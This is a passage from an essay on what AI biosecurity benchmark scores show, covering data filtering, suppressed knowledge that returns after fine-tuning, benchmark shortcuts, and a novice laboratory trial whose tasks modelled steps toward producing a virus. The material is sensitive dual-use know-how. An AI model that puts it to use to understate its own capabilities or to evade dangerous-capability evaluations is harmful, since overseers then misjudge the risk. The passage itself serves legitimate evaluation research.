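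Comparing gpt-oss with other open models takes less evidence than claiming that knowledge is absent, because flawed questions and a poor format may affect two models about equally if they take the same test under the same conditions. The other open models did not get the special training, so Wallace and colleagues underestimated their worst-case abilities. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little to what is already available. However, the comparison can't show that the available models are safe, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could gradually reach a dangerous level.

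### When the model never saw the material

The clearest way to find out what a low score means is to test a model known to lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues created such models by removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data. The filtering had little effect on the models' general knowledge.

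The unfiltered model serves as what laboratory scientists call a positive control. If it also did badly on a test, a low score from the filtered model would say nothing about the filtering. These are the results on WMDP's biology questions for the unfiltered model and one of the filtered ones:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 questions with shortcuts | 868 remaining questions | 1,076 questions, options not shown |
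|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The 405 shortcut questions are those that three larger models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. Shortcuts are common in WMDP, where choosing the longest answer is right 46 percent of the time. The filtered model scored 41.2 percent, which is far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing but below what choosing the longest answer would earn, so its total score is no evidence that it knows any hazardous biology.

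Removing those questions leaves 868, on which the filtered model scores 33.9 percent, about six standard errors above chance. But this subset still contains shortcuts, because O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone. The best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 54.7 percent of the full set correctly this way. Without the 405 questions that all three solved, it still has 291 right answers out of 868, or 33.5 percent. The filtered model scored about the same even though it could read the questions, so its margin above chance may come from clues in the options or from general biology.

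On the cloze test, which hides the options, the filtered model scores 26.8 percent, within the range expected from guessing on 1,076 questions. This is the strongest sign in the table that the knowledge is missing. The format also makes it harder for a model to show what it knows. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scores 72.4 percent on the full multiple-choice test but only 46.3 percent on the cloze test. The unfiltered model's score of 36.3 percent is needed to tell how much of a low score is due to the format.

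The filter might also have removed many multiple-choice questions, leaving the filtered model with less practice at answering them. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave both models further training on almost 100,000 general multiple-choice items, with sensitive biology filtered out. Both models improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained, and unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

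Scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents containing false information about biological threats. They expected scores to fall, but scores rose on several tests. The models can't have learned the right answers from false documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to biological language made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

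The most informative comparison is with models that had learned the material and then received training to suppress it. These suppressed models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the 868 questions, even though they still had the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds of model on text unrelated to biology, the suppressed models' scores on hazardous biology rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not improve.

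A score that stays low after further training is therefore much better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score alone. The filtered models also largely resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this isn't a very large amount of training in absolute terms, and that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

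The amount of filtering seems to matter. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. A model probably still learns a fact that appears in many documents when half of them are removed. A developer who reports filtering the training data therefore still needs test results to show that the knowledge is missing.

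A model can use material it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the source abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A low score without it shows what a model has not memorised, and that missing knowledge matters most for attackers who can't find the right papers themselves.

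## What a high score shows about usable knowledge

A high score has fewer alternative explanations than a low one. Refusals, formatting errors and poor prompts can only lower a score, and a tester can estimate how much luck has raised it. But a model can know a great deal that a novice couldn't use in a lab.

### Recognising, producing and helping

A model that picks the right option out of four has recognised an answer, possibly by elimination or from the wording of the options. Someone asking it for help in a laboratory would have no options to give it. Multiple-response questions demand more because the model has to judge every statement, but the question writer still supplies the true ones.

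SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, the open-ended test that Reflection AI graded with a jury of models, requires the model to write its own answers. Its 96 text-only questions cover knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. PhD-level biologists averaged below 14 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored 68 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Strong models can therefore often produce a correct answer without options to choose from.

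Helping someone carry out laboratory work is harder still, because the user has to ask the right question, notice a bad answer and then do the work by hand. If a procedure depends on eight facts, each like a random question from the constructed test, and a novice asks the model once about each, a mean accuracy of 55.7 percent gives about a 0.9 percent chance that all eight answers are right. If the novice instead asked ten times about each fact and could always recognize the right answer when it appeared, the model's pass@10 of 87.5 percent would raise that chance to 34 percent. A novice following a real procedure would have more room for error, because failed experiments would reveal some mistakes and internet searches would reveal others.

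Novices do benefit from language models on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's own score is a poor estimate of what a novice gets out of it, even when no laboratory is involved.

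### Where the scores stand

These are percentage scores on SecureBio's four knowledge tests. The open-model columns come from Reflection AI's comparison of 13 models that anyone can download, and the GPT-5.5 column comes from SecureBio's tests of a pre-release version.

| Test | Expert reference | Best open model | Beam | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 22.1 | 56.4 | 52 | 52.0 | about 54 |
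| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 33 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 56.2 | about 60 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 31 | 61 | 61 | 64.7 | not given |
| World-Class Biology | 14 | 47.9 | 37.9 | 53.2 | 68 |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the test releases differ and the open models answered just the text-only virology questions, on which experts scored 21.1 percent. The last three expert references are scores that SecureBio says exceed the experts' median, or their mean for World-Class Biology, so the typical expert did somewhat worse.

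The models' lead over individual experts has grown quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A year later, GPT-5.5 beat all the virologists on VCT, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat every expert on all four tests. The comparison with the best experts is noisy because each expert answered only a subset of the questions. One expert outscored GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, but that person had answered only two questions in their field, so the only possible scores were 0, 50 and 100 percent.

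Epoch AI reported in June 2025 that two of the three most common public benchmarks, WMDP and the laboratory test collection LAB-Bench, were largely saturated. The third, VCT, was not, and Epoch AI considers it by far the most informative. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench's protocol questions are based on published protocols with errors added, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

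Models score well below 100 percent on SecureBio's tests, but a test can stop being useful for safety long before scores get that high. Once every model scores well above the experts, the test can no longer clear any of them as safe. On the pathogen test, all 13 open models scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, at least 17 points above the expert reference. The top five were within one point of each other, a gap too small on a 100-question test to show which model knows more.

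Pass@k would remove most of the separation that remains. Suppose each model knows some answers and, on every other question, is right with probability $g$ per attempt. If two models differ by $d$ points in mean accuracy, they differ in pass@k by

$$d\,(1-g)^{k-1}.$$

The pathogen scores span 12.7 points, and allowing ten attempts per question ($k=10$) would narrow that span. With blind guessing on questions with five statements, $g$ is 1 in 32 and the span would be 9.5 points. Models that score this well rarely guess blindly, though, and if partial knowledge gets them to the right selection in one attempt out of five, the span would be 1.7 points. On four-option questions, where blind guessing gives $g = 0.25$, it would be about 1 point. Scoring the models by pass@10 would also inflate their lead over the experts, who had one try at each question.

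### Why failing a test says more than passing it

Testers commonly draw firm conclusions only from low scores on knowledge tests. A model that can't answer questions about a failed experiment is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through one, but answering them correctly meets only one of several requirements for doing so. Epoch AI considers poor results a good sign that a model adds little risk, but calls good results "highly ambiguous".

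A model's failure is reassuring only if answering the questions is easier than giving a novice the help they would need, and if the model fails clearly after serious elicitation. VCT may not meet the first condition. Its questions come from working virologists and concern problems that arise well into a project, while a beginner may need plain instructions for the first week. A model could fail VCT and still teach the basics well.

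It is also too strong to say that success shows nothing. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could give a novice material help. Assume that 95 percent of models with this ability beat the expert score on a test. How much the result should change the developer's estimate depends on how often models without the ability beat the experts too:

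| Models without the ability that beat the experts | Estimate after a high score | Estimate after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 2% |
| 80% | 23% | 6% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, both passing and failing are informative, although failing is more so. In the last row, every model passes whether it is dangerous or not, so the developer learns nothing. Anything that raises scores without adding usable knowledge, such as saturation or pass@k on lettered options, moves a test down this table.

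Critics object that companies use this ambiguity to their own advantage, treating a low score as evidence of safety but answering a high score by saying that real laboratory work is different. The companies then build a harder test and the cycle starts again. The critics' main complaint is that companies rarely state in their safety reports what result would change their conclusion, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

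Even a published threshold can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic set the trial's threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet, who scored 25 percent. That puts the threshold at 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100 percent, and the report didn't give the range of possible scores.

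One argument for knowledge tests is that they take little time and effort and give early results. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. It ran four knowledge tests and two sets of computer-based tasks, and its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. The laboratory trial described below took eight weeks at the bench, and its results appeared six months later. If a developer waited for trial results before every release, the model tested would always be old by the time they arrived. Public question sets also come with sample questions, so outsiders can at least see what kind of question a score is based on.

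A developer can also treat a high score as a reason for stricter safeguards without treating it as proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it did not claim to have shown that the model would. Epoch AI thought the decision was largely justified, although it also judged that the existing tests gave no strong evidence of danger. I think this is the most defensible use of a high score. The developer can no longer argue that the model knows too little to be dangerous, so it needs another argument or better safeguards.

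### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence on whether models with high scores give people practical help comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One could use the internet with all language models blocked. The other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models.

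Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene-delivery virus common in research. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

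Four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

Other results favoured the models. On cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the comparison group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after the trial, which pooled all five tasks, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest reduction in the chance of success, no effect and more than a doubling.

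The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference at the success rates it observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. Outside forecasters also expected a clear gap. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts from their companion survey as 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the model group. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the model gave no help.

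Still, the models in the trial already outscored most virologists on written tests, and the average benefit was at best modest. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Benchmark questions are written by experts in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong reply. Novices may also have got less help from the models than the models could give. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

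In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and participants couldn't judge the answers. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were right about equally often. Asking again doesn't help a user who can't tell which answer is right, so mean accuracy is a much better guide here than pass@k.

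### What the trial implies for newer models

The trial included o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only for its last weeks. On the full virology test, o3 scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 percent. Nobody can tell from that roughly ten-point gap how many more novices would succeed, so it matters why the models' help fell short in 2025.

Better answers would change little if manual skill was the main obstacle in the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that incorrect advice was an obstacle too. The team, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went through the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while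 a 2026 model got both right. The accuracy of advice also rose over that period, so at least one obstacle in the trial has shrunk. The reanalysis doesn't show that novices with the newer model would have finished the sequence, because no novice has used it for that.

Some biologists doubt that a lack of manual skill offers much protection. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives this view some support. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a mentor, although it was supposed to depend on know-how learned from one. But nearly everyone in both groups failed the later tasks, which is hard to reconcile with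 the idea that the whole route is easy.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk from leading models. Their participants worked in short daily sessions for eight weeks with brief training in prompting, and a determined attacker could have more time and training. But the trial also supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Its upper limit of about 2.6 times per task is a useful check on the more dramatic claims about mid-2025 models, but it doesn't apply to a model released a year later.

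### How one developer used its scores

Reflection AI's assessment of Beam shows how little one can conclude from a high score alone. Beam came first among the 13 open models on the pathogen test, scoring nearly twice the expert reference, and tied for third on the virology test. It also beat the experts on the other two tests. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", as it did its risks for chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

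Under Reflection AI's Open Safety Framework, Beam's "Limited" rating means that it does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. The rating does not depend on how Beam compares with experts. Beam's lead on the pathogen test was only 0.3 points, too small to count, and it ranked eighth on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. Reflection AI also notes what the tests leave out. For molecular biology, it states that scores don't establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's performance.

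As further evidence, the company ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic influenza virus, and an expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of that group's points.

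Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material help to novices, but the trial is too weak to support that conclusion. One plan in ten scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can't measure what either model adds beyond the internet. It is somewhat better evidence that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, though still limited.

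It makes sense for a developer about to publish a model to compare it with its rivals. An attacker who can already download Kimi K3 gains little from Beam if the two are about equally capable, and withholding Beam would protect nobody. But the rivals keep improving, so a series of such ratings could permit the gradual rise in risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Reflection AI also doesn't say in its determination how far ahead of the field a model would have to be before its rating changed, so the critics' complaint applies here too.

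OpenAI used an absolute threshold for GPT-5.6, judging whether its models had reached a dangerous level. It treats Sol and the two cheaper models in the family as High capability in biology and chemistry, and it added safeguards for the release. Reflection AI judged whether Beam increased the existing risk, so its "Limited" rating doesn't contradict OpenAI's "High" rating. Sol and Beam differ by only a couple of points on their respective versions of the virology test, although Sol is far ahead on World-Class Biology. A reader who sees only the ratings could easily conclude that one model knows dangerous biology and the other doesn't.
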